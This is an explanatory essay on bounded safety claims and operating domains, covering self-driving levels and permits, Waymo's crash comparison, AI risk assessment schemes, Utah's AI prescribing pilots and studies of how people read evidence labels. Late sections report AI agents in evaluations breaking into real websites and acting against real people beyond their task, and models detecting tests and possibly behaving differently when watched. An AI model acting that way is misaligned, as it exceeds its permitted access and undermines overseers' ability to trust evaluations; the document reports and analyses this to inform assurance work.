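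Koopman's alternative has four modes, defined by what the person has to do. In *assistive* mode, the person drives with help from the car. In *supervised* mode, the car steers and controls its speed while the person watches the road. In *automated* mode, the person can look away from the road. In *autonomous* mode, the car doesn't need a driver. These names are easier to understand than six numbers and harder to inflate with a suffix like "++", but they still leave out the operating domain. A reader can't tell from "automated", any more than from "Level 3", whether Drive Pilot works at night.

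Defenders reply that J3016 was meant as a classification, and that it is unfair to criticise it for not being a safety test. *Autonomous Vehicle Engineering*, an SAE magazine, calls the scale "industry-defining" and "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). A later SAE report, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), argues that J3016's shared vocabulary helped engineers learn from one another, and that later editions focused more on the people in the car.

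The defence answers the criticism that the levels fail to measure safety, which they were never meant to do, but it is weaker against the criticism that they confuse the public. One of J3016's guiding principles is that it should be useful in "engineering, law, media, and public discourse". Its intended readers therefore include people who would see the number in a headline and never open the 41-page document, much as buyers saw "EAL4" without seeing the security target. A new edition could do more for those readers, and ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the international version, is now listed as due for revision.

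### Permits and laws

Regulators have started to use domains as well as levels. In California, a manufacturer that wants to offer automated vehicles to the public must explain how they meet the definition of Level 3, 4 or 5, identify their operating domain, and describe any common conditions in which they can't operate. But the California DMV asks the manufacturer to certify that it has tested the vehicles and "is satisfied" that they are safe, so the claim about safety within the domain is the manufacturer's own opinion.

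New rules that California approved in April 2026 require more evidence. According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), companies must test first with a safety driver and then without one before they can apply to deploy. Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Companies must also submit a structured safety case.

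By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury gives an upper limit of only 6,000 injuries per 100 million miles, which is about 78 times the rate of reported injuries among human drivers in Kalra and Paddock's study. A claim that the vehicles are as safe as human drivers must therefore rest almost entirely on the safety case.

The rules also allow a domain to shrink at short notice. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that emergency officials can close an area electronically, for example around a fire. Companies then have two minutes to direct their vehicles out of it.

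Early testing has looser geographical limits. As of 23 October 2026, California DMV (2026) listed 26 companies, including Mercedes-Benz's research arm, that could test with a safety driver on any public road in the state. At this stage, the state relies on the safety driver for protection rather than on a small operating domain.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not use the SAE levels. Its test is whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, without anyone watching the road, in the locations and circumstances it is intended for. "Safely" means to an "acceptably safe standard", a vague phrase that also appears at the top of many safety cases. Ministers must define it more specifically in a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act also lets the government restrict the use of terms such as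 "self-driving" in marketing. It became law in May 2024, and in June 2025 the government said it planned full implementation in the second half of 2027.

UN Regulation No. 157, the basis for Drive Pilot's approval in Germany, originally covered only lane keeping at up to 60 km/h on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a barrier between the two directions of traffic. Since January 2023 it has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Mercedes-Benz's approval for 95 km/h was therefore below the regulation's maximum speed. UN negotiators have also drafted a regulation for automated driving that is not limited to motorways and relies on a safety case and checks on how the manufacturer manages safety.

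### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has made one of the most detailed claims about safety within a domain. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* in 2025. They counted crashes in which a Waymo car had nobody behind the wheel, up to the end of January 2025, regardless of who was at fault. The main results can be written as a bounded claim:

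Up to January 2025, Waymo had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries per mile than human drivers of similar vehicles on similar roads. The comparison covers surface streets in the parts of Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin where Waymo operated.

The study found an even larger difference for collisions between vehicles at junctions, where crashes with any reported injury were 96% less common. The 95% confidence interval is 87% to 99%, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Kusano and colleagues divided the crashes into 11 types, and Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of them.

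The choice of human benchmark matters as much as the number of miles driven. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles on easy streets and 6 on hard ones, and drive equally far on both, for an average of 4. A robotaxi that uses only the easy streets and has 3 crashes per million miles would look 25% safer than the average human, but its crash rate would be 50% higher than that of humans on the same streets. Kusano and colleagues reduced this problem by matching the human data to Waymo's locations, road types and vehicle types.

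Their comparison still has weaknesses. The company supplied its own mileage data and its employees did the analysis, although the crash data came from reports that US law requires. The benchmark for minor injuries also depends on an estimate of how many crashes human drivers never report.

The claim is about injuries and doesn't cover freeways, snow or other cities. Its 56.7 million miles are only about a fifth of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed for a claim about deaths. These limits appear in the study but not in the summary "Waymo is 85% safer than humans".

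### Where operating domains fall short

ISO admits that no practical definition of an operating domain will cover everything a car meets where people use it. PAS 1883 mentions hail, freezing rain and solar flares as possible additions, but a developer may still forget to list a mattress on the motorway. Treating anything unlisted as outside the domain would protect the developer, but then almost every journey would contain something outside it. ISO takes the opposite approach for zones, where everything inside is part of the domain unless the developer explicitly excludes it. This gives the developer a reason to look for problems, but it isn't evidence that the car can handle the ones the developer missed.

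Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, suggest that developers monitor vehicles after release, since they can't foresee every situation. Developers should reassess the risk when an assumption turns out to be wrong and, in severe cases, ground the fleet. They can then update the definition of the operating domain or fix the software, but only after at least one car has encountered the unforeseen situation.

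Developers can also choose a domain that makes their system look good. ISO lets the manufacturer set the boundary, and SAE International notes that it may reflect expected revenue or how the company manages business risk. A company can reasonably start on easy roads, but it shouldn't advertise the result without stating the domain, compare it with human driving in all conditions, or decide after a crash that the car was outside its domain. A regulator can prevent the last of these by recording the domain before the cars start driving and counting every crash that happens while the system is on.

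Even a well-chosen boundary protects people only if the car detects the crossing. A driver can see that it is dark, but she can't tell whether the rain has just reached 7.6 mm an hour. Khastgir warns that rain at the car's location may be much heavier than the average for the area, so a weather service can't tell either. At Level 3 the person may be watching a film, so she probably won't react to a gradual change unless the car asks her to.

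Suppose a car leaves its operating domain once every 50 hours of automated driving, on average, and detects 99% of these exits. It will miss one exit every 5,000 hours. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, each driving itself for an hour a day, that is one undetected exit every five days. Most will do no harm, just as most drivers who miss a speed sign don't crash. But evidence from inside the domain doesn't show how the car will behave outside it. ISO therefore recommends testing inside the domain, at its boundary and outside it.

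Finally, companies expand where their cars drive. In November 2025, Waymo began taking public passengers on freeways, which were not part of the crash comparison. heise online's *Autonomous Cars* reports that California has also allowed it to drive in a much larger area, as far as the Mexican border, although carrying paying passengers there required a separate permit. The 56.7 million miles are still good evidence that Waymo can build a safe system. A new suburb of Los Angeles may be very similar to the old ones, but the miles are much weaker evidence of how safely the cars would drive on icy roads.

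A fleet-wide crash rate would be slow to reveal a problem in one city. If Waymo added 1 million miles in a snowy city and crashed four times as often there as elsewhere, its overall crash rate would rise by only about 5%. People in that city would need a separate figure, which would be based on very few miles for the first few months.

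## Whether a general-purpose AI model can have an operating domain

A car's engineers can list the roads and weather they designed it for, but the developer of a general-purpose language model has no comparable list, because users decide what the model is for, often long after its release. One model may help a pharmacist check an adult's tablets and a student write a wedding speech. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives this variety of uses as one reason the risks of general-purpose AI are hard to reduce. People use these systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated, so it is hard to assure that the systems are safe in all of them.

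### Khlaaf's proposal

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, Heidy Khlaaf proposes extending the operating domain from cars to AI in general. She argues that assessing a general model without an operating domain is "intractable", because the model has too many applications, each with its own risks. An assessor should instead choose one application, define the conditions of use and look for hazards within them, then do the same for the next.

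Her own lists contain 17 fields of application, eight kinds of people who may be involved and 19 personal characteristics, such as age and pregnancy, which makes 2,584 combinations. The pharmacy's assessor needed 3,000 queries to support one claim. Doing the same for every combination would take nearly 8 million marked answers for each model version, even though the fields are so broad that one covers all of human health.

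Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every use. She thinks it would be unproductive to assume that someone must first work out how to evaluate a general model for all conceivable tasks.

Aviation supports her argument a little less than it seems to, because US regulators also certify aircraft engines separately. An engine maker can show how its engine copes with rain or a bird strike before anyone has chosen an aircraft for it, and the aircraft then needs its own certificate. By analogy, some claims could apply to a model alone, while a dose checker built on it would need further evidence. The analogy is limited because a model, unlike an engine, does thousands of different jobs.

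*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that judging safety is different from judging skill at arithmetic, because a few serious deviations can change the overall verdict on safety. For example, we wouldn't call a pharmacist "99.7% honest" if he stole from the till one day a year. This also answers a sceptic who might point out that we call a student good at arithmetic without testing her on every possible sum.

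*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) takes a harder line than Khlaaf and calls "Safe General-Purpose AI" an oxymoron. It draws on Leveson's view that claims about the safety of software are meaningless without the context in which people use it, and concludes that people should build simpler systems for many safety-critical jobs. This may be right for some jobs, but it doesn't follow from the difficulty of testing. A simpler dose checker would be easier to test but might still make more mistakes with badly worded prescriptions, so a hospital would want error rates for both systems.

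### The pharmacy assistant in five categories

Khlaaf sorts the conditions of use into five categories. Applied to the pharmacy assistant, they might look like this:

| Category | What it covers in the pharmacy | A hazard it brings to mind |
|---|---|---|
| **Application** | Human health, and within it the checking of adult oral doses | A pharmacist asks the assistant to plan a whole course of treatment |
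| **Users and agents** | Pharmacists, the patients whose details they type in, the developer | A nurse uses a pharmacist's login at night |
| **Vector** (the part of the system through which harm could arise) | The model, the drug database, the link between them, the screen | The link fails and the assistant answers without the database |
| **Protected characteristics** | Age, pregnancy, disability, health status, language | A normal adult dose harms a pregnant patient |
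| **Assets** | Patient records, the drug database, money | Someone steals the query log |

The assessor scores each hazard for severity and frequency, and combines the two scores into a risk index. The developer then adds safeguards and the assessor rescores the hazards. They repeat these two steps until no unacceptable risk remains.

For example, the pharmacy claim covers adult oral doses, including those for pregnant patients, but nobody checked how many of the 3,000 test queries were about pregnant patients. If only a few were, the claim needs either more tests on pregnancy or an exception for it.

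Under the users category, the assessor also has to establish what the pharmacist is there to do. Khlaaf lists nine possible roles for a person working alongside an AI system, including correcting its output, slowing the process down and being accountable for the result. If the hospital expects the pharmacist to catch errors but gives her ten seconds per prescription, her only role may be to be accountable for the result.

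The scheme is weaker on frequencies. Khlaaf leaves estimating them to later research, and one of her examples labels probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 "occasional". That label would apply both to an assistant that makes a harmful error in 1 of 900 queries and to one that does so in 1 of 11.

Some of the categories also aren't operating conditions in the sense that car engineers use. A car can check whether it is dark, but the list of assets describes what people could lose, not when they should stop relying on the assistant. The scheme is therefore more useful for finding hazards than for setting limits, and somebody still has to work out the limits from the hazards. A list of categories and subcategories may not be enough for that. Wiesbrock thinks complex domains need a description that can express how things are related, which such a list can't do. In the pharmacy, for example,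 kidney disease matters much more for some drugs than for others.

### Deriving a domain from data

Engineers could also start from records of how people have used a system. The European aviation safety regulator already applies the idea of an operating domain to any AI-based system, according to Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*. The authors, who work at the German Aerospace Center, developed a method for cases in which experts can't write down all the conditions and how they depend on each other:

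1. Record the conditions in which the system has operated, such as altitude and speed. Each set of conditions is a point.
2. Surround each point with a zone of influence, which is strongest at the point and fades with distance. Points with close neighbours get wider zones, and isolated points get narrow ones.
3. For any new set of conditions, combine the influence of all the recorded points into a score between 0 and 1.
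4. If experts have labelled some conditions as outside the domain, shrink the nearby zones until those conditions score close to 0.
5. Use records that were set aside earlier to choose a cut-off, so that the domain wrongly excludes no more than, say, 10% of acceptable conditions.

If the influences of the recorded points on a new point are α₁, α₂ and so on, its score is:

> α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ)

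If two nearby points have influences of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. A system could warn its operator as the score falls towards the cut-off.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one that gives vertical advice and one that gives horizontal. They already knew the correct domains, so they could check the results. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside a domain belonged there. But at the calibrated cut-off, it recognised only 59% of the conditions in the vertical system's domain and 46% of those in the horizontal system's, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of either domain.

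For a safety claim, wrongly excluding acceptable conditions is better than wrongly including unacceptable ones. In one test, a simpler method that draws a tight boundary around all the recorded points wrongly accepted 55% of the conditions from a region that the researchers had deliberately excluded. The new method wrongly accepted 4% without any information about that region, and less than 1% after the researchers had labelled examples from it.

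Neither method can show whether a system works well within the boundary. As Christensen and colleagues acknowledge, the derived domain shows where data are plentiful, not which conditions are safe. If the pharmacy's log contained thousands of questions about newborns and the assistant got many of them wrong, those questions would still be inside the domain unless somebody labelled them as outside.

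The method would also be hard to apply to language. Altitude and speed are each a single number, but a computer may need hundreds of numbers to represent the meaning of a question. Christensen and colleagues had trouble with only five numbers when data were sparse. With a fixed cut-off, changing one setting raised the best overlap between the derived domain and the correct one from 3% to 59%.

*Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on railways, says it is feasible to detect when a system's input no longer matches its operating domain and training data. This is more plausible for a camera on a train than for typed questions. For example, "Is 5 ml twice a day right?" looks the same whether the patient is a four-year-old or a 40-year-old.

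### Claims that should hold in any use

An operating domain is the wrong tool for one important kind of claim. Here is an invented example:

> With web search and 100 hours of effort, a person with no training in biology cannot use model version 7 to plan the production of a dangerous virus.

Like the pharmacy claim, the virus claim has limits: a model version, a tool, an amount of effort and a level of skill. But it applies no matter what people use the model for, because it would be useless if it held only for users with good intentions.

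The two claims also need different evidence. A random sample of ordinary queries can support the pharmacy claim, but it would almost never include a serious attempt to make a virus. To test the virus claim, skilled testers have to try as hard as they can to get the model to help. A single success shows that the claim is false, but if every attempt fails, either the model can't help or the testers weren't good enough.

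Most safety evaluations test a model without regard to who will use it or how. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises this approach because its scores often fail to predict how well systems perform in practice. This is a serious problem for a dose checker, but it matters less for a claim about what a model can't do, because that claim has to be true for every user.

Claims about what a model can't do are easy to invalidate by accident. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that new tools or instructions can change what a system can do, so evidence about one configuration may leave important questions about another unanswered. If the developer gave model version 7 access to laboratory software, the virus claim would no longer apply, even though the model itself was the same.

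### Indications for use and intended purpose

Medical regulators have limited claims to specific uses for decades. A manufacturer selling a medical device in the United States has to state the device's *indications for use*, which are the conditions it will diagnose or treat and the patients it is for. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Its indications covered only adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with this damage, and only photographs from one model of camera. In a trial of 900 patients, it correctly identified about 87% of those with more than mild damage and about 90% of those without.

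Doctors may still use a device for something else, which is called *off-label use*. The manufacturer generally can't promote it for that purpose, but US law leaves the decision to the doctor. A pharmacist who asked the assistant about a newborn would be doing something similar. But a doctor who uses a device off-label usually knows it and has a professional duty to weigh the risk, whereas the pharmacist may never have seen the assistant's limits.

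The manufacturer also has some control over which uses count as intended. Under US rules, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use its device off-label isn't enough by itself to make that use an intended one. A developer could therefore describe its product as a dose checker for adults, while knowing from its logs that many customers ask about children.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for systems with a purpose and for general-purpose models. A system's *intended purpose* is the use its provider intends, including the "specific context and conditions of use", as described in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the risks of that use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse. This closes part of the gap in the American approach, since a provider can easily foresee questions about children in a pharmacy.

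The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to do many different tasks competently. The model's developer must document it, including its intended tasks, but doesn't have to choose a single purpose. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them with simulated attacks, reduce very large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Another organisation that makes a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose takes over the provider's duties. The law therefore sets an operating domain for the system and mostly leaves the model without one, much as aviation regulators treat aircraft and engines separately.

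### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026, a start-up called Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The state's AI office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a "limited, supervised period", as explained in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The permission can be written in one sentence:

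> For 12 months, Nolla's AI may prescribe drugs from a short list of skin treatments to Utah residents aged 18 or over with mild to moderate acne.

Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces from five angles. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, if a patient needs a drug that doesn't go on the skin, the case goes to a human clinician. The product itself therefore enforces part of the domain. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages of review:

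| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| **2** | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| **3** | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement with doctors and no serious harm to any patient. Suppose the agreement target means at least 95 of the first 100 cases. A system that doctors would agree with 97% of the time in the long run has a 92% chance of passing. At 90% agreement, the chance is only 6%, so 100 patients is enough to catch a system that often disagrees with doctors.

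A few hundred patients without serious harm are not enough to rule out rare harm. By the rule of three, 100 such patients give an upper limit of 3% on the rate of serious harm, and 500 give 0.6%. Two doctors also protect the first 100 patients, so a clean record in that stage is evidence about the AI and the doctors together. Because the doctors are reviewing a prescription that the AI has already written, they may agree with it more readily than if they had examined the patient first.

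The monthly sample could miss a fairly common fault. If the AI wrote 400 prescriptions a month and 1 in 100 was unsuitable, a review of 40 would include none of the unsuitable ones about two times out of three. This risk is reasonable to accept for acne, because the treatments are familiar and serious harm is unlikely. KSL quotes Nolla's chief medical adviser as saying that the company had tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but the error rate would be more useful than the number of cases.

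An earlier Utah pilot had a much broader domain. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes Doctronic's AI system, which renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Doctors review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If each patient renewed one drug, there would be fewer than seven cases per drug on average. Six cases without an error give an upper limit of 39% on the error rate, so the review can support a claim about renewals in general but not about most individual drugs.

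The terms of Nolla's permission do more than usual to prevent misplaced trust. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives Nolla relief from the rules only for the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any change to the proposal. The state expressly does not endorse or approve the technology. Nolla may publish facts about the pilot, but its advertising can't imply an endorsement, and its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm.

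Nolla accurately announced the first pilot "authorized by a state regulator" to let AI issue initial prescriptions, but a patient could easily misread "authorized" as meaning that the state had checked the system and found it safe. The company also hopes to expand: its medical adviser would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and the company is exploring birth control. Results from 500 adults with acne would provide some evidence about treating 16-year-olds with acne, but almost none about prescribing contraceptives.

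### Users and attackers outside the domain

A pharmacist can ask about a newborn even if the written limits exclude newborns. The developer of a product with a narrow job can add barriers, such as requiring an age in every query or offering only certain drugs. Even imperfect barriers help, because halving the use outside the tested scope almost halves the guaranteed upper limit on harmful errors in the earlier pharmacy calculation.

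An operating domain is harder to define for a chatbot open to the public. Its developer could publish an error rate for common medical questions, but most of what people ask would fall outside any list of tested uses, and blocking all of it would make the chatbot much less useful. A realistic goal is to make bounded claims about the most common and most dangerous uses, and to state clearly that all other uses are untested.

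Attackers are a different problem because they look for conditions in which the system fails. The security requirements for Windows 2000 assumed "non-hostile" users, and a bounded claim about pharmacists makes the same assumption without stating it. For Khlaaf, safety means protecting the world from the system, and security means protecting the system from hostile people. She treats an attack as one type of hazard, so an assessor can analyze it alongside other hazards. A claim that covers attacks would need to state what the attacker knows, which tools they have and how long they may try. Such a claim limits the attacker's resources but not the purpose of the attack, so it is closer to the virus claim than to an operating domain.

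### Agents that left their test environments

A car leaves its operating domain when the rain gets heavier or the lane markings end. An AI *agent*, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, can also leave its domain through its own actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 700 agents had taken part. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some US government agency sites. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

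Government testers had a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's evaluations took sustained action against real people, beyond the task they had been given. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Before resuming them, it tightened control of internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designs tests.

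We can't infer from these incidents how often an agent would leave its domain in ordinary use, because OpenAI and the institute were both testing hacking ability, and a dose checker without internet access has far fewer ways out. But the incidents are good evidence against assuming that an agent will stay inside its domain because it was told to, or because its environment is supposed to be isolated. The claim that "the assistant can reach only the drug database" needs its own evidence, such as a security team's failed attempts to reach anything else. The most reliable barriers work whatever the model does. For example, an assistant whose account has no permission to change prescriptions can't change one by mistake.

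Developers can also monitor agents, often by having one AI system review another's actions and written reasoning. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes monitoring as a core safeguard because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended. But the institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

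### Models that suspect a test

The pharmacy's 3,000-query test relies on the assistant answering test queries the same way as real ones, which may not be true of recent models. The AI Security Institute found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. OpenAI also says its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Models can recognize a test from inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses.

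More test queries wouldn't solve this problem. If an assistant were careful during tests and careless at other times, 30,000 test queries without a failure would be as misleading as 3,000. Being tested would in effect be one of the conditions that define the operating domain, and the evidence would apply only under that condition.

However, a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. The 96% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same model suspects a test in ordinary use. If that rate were just as high, suspicion alone would not distinguish tests from real use.

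For an everyday product, the best remedy is to check answers that real users have already received. Two pharmacists could mark a random sample of 3,000 of the assistant's answers from the previous month. Doctors in Utah will similarly review prescriptions afterwards. This works for errors that are common enough to appear in a sample and mild enough for a hospital to tolerate a few. Nobody can use it to show that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, because the first failure might be the disaster the claim was meant to rule out.

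## How people extend trust beyond what was tested

The hospital could label the assistant "Tested only for adult oral doses" on the pharmacist's screen. The label can protect a newborn who needs an infusion only if the pharmacist notices it, understands that the infusion falls outside it, and checks the dose another way. If 70% of the pharmacists who reach each step complete it, only about a third will complete all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%).

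Most experiments on labels test only the middle step, understanding. Researchers show people a label and ask what it means, so participants don't have to notice it in a busy shop, and a wrong answer has no consequences. People have misunderstood many labels even under these easier conditions.

### Evidence grades on food labels

American food companies print claims such as "Calcium may reduce the risk of osteoporosis" on their packaging. Rules from 1993 allowed such a claim only if experts broadly agreed that the evidence supported it. In 1999, a federal court objected that the FDA had not considered whether a disclaimer could keep weaker claims from misleading people. The agency responded with four levels of evidence, from A for claims that experts broadly accept to D for claims with very little support. Like the 95% in the pharmacy claim, each level applies to the evidence for one statement,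 not to the product.

Derby and Levy (2005), in *Effects of Strength of Science Disclaimers on the Communication Impacts of Health Claims*, an FDA working paper, compared four ways to show levels B, C and D to shoppers. Claims at level A had no disclaimer, as on real packaging. A level C claim looked like this in each format:

| Format | What the shopper saw |
|---|---|
| **Words after the claim** | The claim, then a statement that the evidence is "limited and inconclusive" |
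| **Words before the claim** | A statement that the evidence is "limited and not conclusive", then the claim |
| **Grade in a sentence** | The claim, then a sentence giving the evidence a "C" on a scale from A (strongest) to D (weakest) |
| **Grade in a graphic** | The claim and four boxes, with a tick beside "C. Some Evidence" |

Interviewers in five shopping malls showed 1,920 adults mock labels for orange juice, tuna, eggs and spaghetti sauce. Each person looked at two labels and rated how certain the evidence was, from 1 to 7. On average, shoppers who saw letter grades rated the evidence as less certain when the grade was lower. Adjectives describing the evidence had no such effect, and people who read that it was "very limited and preliminary" did not rate it reliably lower than people who read that it was "promising but not conclusive".

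The letter grades also had an unwanted effect. Shoppers who saw a B on the tuna or a C on the eggs thought the evidence was more certain than did shoppers who saw the same claim with no grade. Only the D on the spaghetti sauce made the evidence seem less certain. Under the FDA's scheme, a claim with no disclaimer was supposed to have the strongest evidence, but shoppers could not learn this from the label.

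Derby and Levy suggest that people see health claims as marketing and take a mild disclaimer as a sign that the manufacturer is trying to be fair. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, the developer of a dose checker could gain trust by admitting that its evidence is only moderate. That would help buyers if competing products had no evidence but mislead them if one had excellent evidence and no grade, so buyers can compare grades safely only if every product has one.

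Shoppers who first read a one-page summary of the science behind a claim were no less certain than those who saw only the bare claim on a label, even when the summary pointed out major weaknesses. The disclaimers also had no significant effect on how much good people expected the food to do them, so a shopper could understand that the evidence was weak and still expect the same benefit.

### Better words and misleading averages

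Other wording may still work, even though those adjectives failed. *Assessing Consumer Perceptions of Health Claims* (2006), a US Federal Trade Commission staff comparison of five studies, describes two tests of wording with very different results.

In the first study, the International Food Information Council (IFIC) asked people to rank four claims, in the FDA's wording, by how certain they were. Only 22% got the order right, compared with about 4% expected from guessing. A third of participants thought the weakest claim was the most certain.

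The other test used blunter sentences in vitamin advertisements. Among people who read that scientists had "now proven" that the vitamins reduce the risk of cancer, 58% thought scientists were sure. That share fell to 22% when the advertisement described the evidence as promising but unfinished, to 10% when it mentioned that some studies had found no protection, and to 5% when it included a boxed warning that most studies had found no benefit.

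These sentences told readers what scientists had found or still had to do, which is easier to picture than the difference between "limited" and "preliminary". The test was also easier because the strongest advertisement ended with "It's a fact!", which no honest assessor would write. Still, "we tested no questions about children" would probably work better on the pharmacist's screen than "evidence for paediatric use is limited".

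FTC staff also looked at how individual answers varied and found that 40% of the shoppers in Derby and Levy's experiment who read that the evidence about spaghetti sauce was graded D still rated its certainty at 5 or more out of 7. A label can therefore move the average rating in the right direction while leaving a large minority mistaken. For a warning about newborns, the size of that minority matters more than the average.

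### When readers grade the whole product

A shopper who sees a "B" for the strength of the evidence behind a health claim on tuna may think the grade rates the tuna. *Dissecting qualified health claims* reports experiments in which a report card helped people tell stronger claims from weaker ones. But many of the thoughts participants listed suggested that they were using the grade to judge the quality of the whole product instead of the evidence for the claim. FTC staff describe the participants as 372 college students, who are probably more used to letter grades than most people.

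It is unclear how common this mistake is. FTC staff found little sign of it in IFIC's much larger survey of 5,642 people. Respondents rated products with graded health claims about the same for quality and safety as products that only stated their nutrient content. But *Qualified Health Claim Language affects Purchase Intentions for Green Tea Products* concludes from earlier research that most American consumers mistake these claims for a sign of product quality.

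The FDA's later and larger *Experimental Study of Qualified Health Claims* addressed some of these problems. Between March and May 2007, 7,440 people each looked at one label online. The researchers compared the wording then in use with two alternatives. One added "very strong scientific evidence suggests" to the best-supported claims. The other gave every claim a letter grade, including an A for the strongest, so that people no longer had to guess what a missing grade meant.

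People again distinguished the levels best when they were shown as letter grades. They could tell all four apart on dietary supplements, but on foods they could not reliably distinguish one of the two A claims from the B claim. For both foods and supplements, though, a B still made people more confident in the advertised benefit than the same claim with no grade. FDA concluded that none of the schemes was entirely effective.

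The researchers asked people how likely each product was to prevent diseases that its claim did not mention. Neither wording scheme clearly changed the answers, but several of the letter grades lowered people's expectations of this extra protection.

At least some people seem to have treated the grade as applying to one claim only, since an A on one food and a B on a supplement also lowered expectations about other diseases. A bad grade could make a product look bad for everything. For example, a D for green tea and cancer might make people doubt that the tea helps the heart. But that would not explain the effect of the A or the B. These results are encouraging for a verdict that combines a bounded claim with a grade for its evidence.

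The experiment also tested an explicit statement of scope, a line on some labels saying that the rating was not a grade for "the product's quality, safety, or overall healthfulness". According to FDA, this line had no statistically significant effect on any of the participants' ratings. People may have overlooked the line, misread it, or read it without changing their judgments, and the experiment could not show which. The reason matters when choosing a remedy, because larger print would help only the people who overlooked the line.

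### Low-carb beer

A claim can be true, narrow and exact and still make people think better of the whole product. Yusoff, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the effects of nutrition-related claims*, showed 2,034 Australian drinkers pictures of alcoholic drinks in sets of three. The drinks in each set contained the same amount of alcohol. Everyone rated the drinks without claims, then again after the researchers added claims about carbohydrates, sugar or energy to two of the three.

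| Claim | Rated the drink healthy before | Rated it healthy with the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Carbohydrates** | 13% | 26% |
| **Sugar** | 18% | 31% |
| **Energy** | 21% | 33% |

Ratings of the drinks without claims fell slightly, so people had not simply become more generous the second time. Precise claims such as "86 cals" raised the healthy ratings by 10 to 13 percentage points, only slightly less than vaguer ones such as "low carb", which raised them by 13 or 14.

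Some of the drinkers may have reasoned correctly that less sugar is slightly better for them, but that is a weak reason to call an alcoholic drink healthy. A hospital could make the same mistake with the pharmacy claim. It could take an error limit of 1 in 1,000 for adult tablets as a sign that the assistant is careful in general, and the precision of the figure might do nothing to prevent this.

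Yusoff and colleagues also asked people which drink they would buy. Claims about carbohydrates and energy changed their choices by no more than about one percentage point. "Low sugar" raised a drink's share by 6 points, but stating an exact sugar content lowered it by 7. People's opinions changed much more consistently than their choices did, although the survey's purchases were hypothetical.

### What drivers infer from a name

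Carmakers' product names contain even less information than a grade. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit funded by car insurers, asked American drivers about five systems then on sale, all of them SAE Level 2 systems, which need constant supervision. According to Sumagaysay (2019), in *Study*, 2,005 people took part in October and November 2018. The IIHS told them the names of the systems, but not who made them or what they did.

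IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports that 48% of people asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than 33% thought so for Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus or ProPilot Assist. Six per cent thought it would be all right to take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

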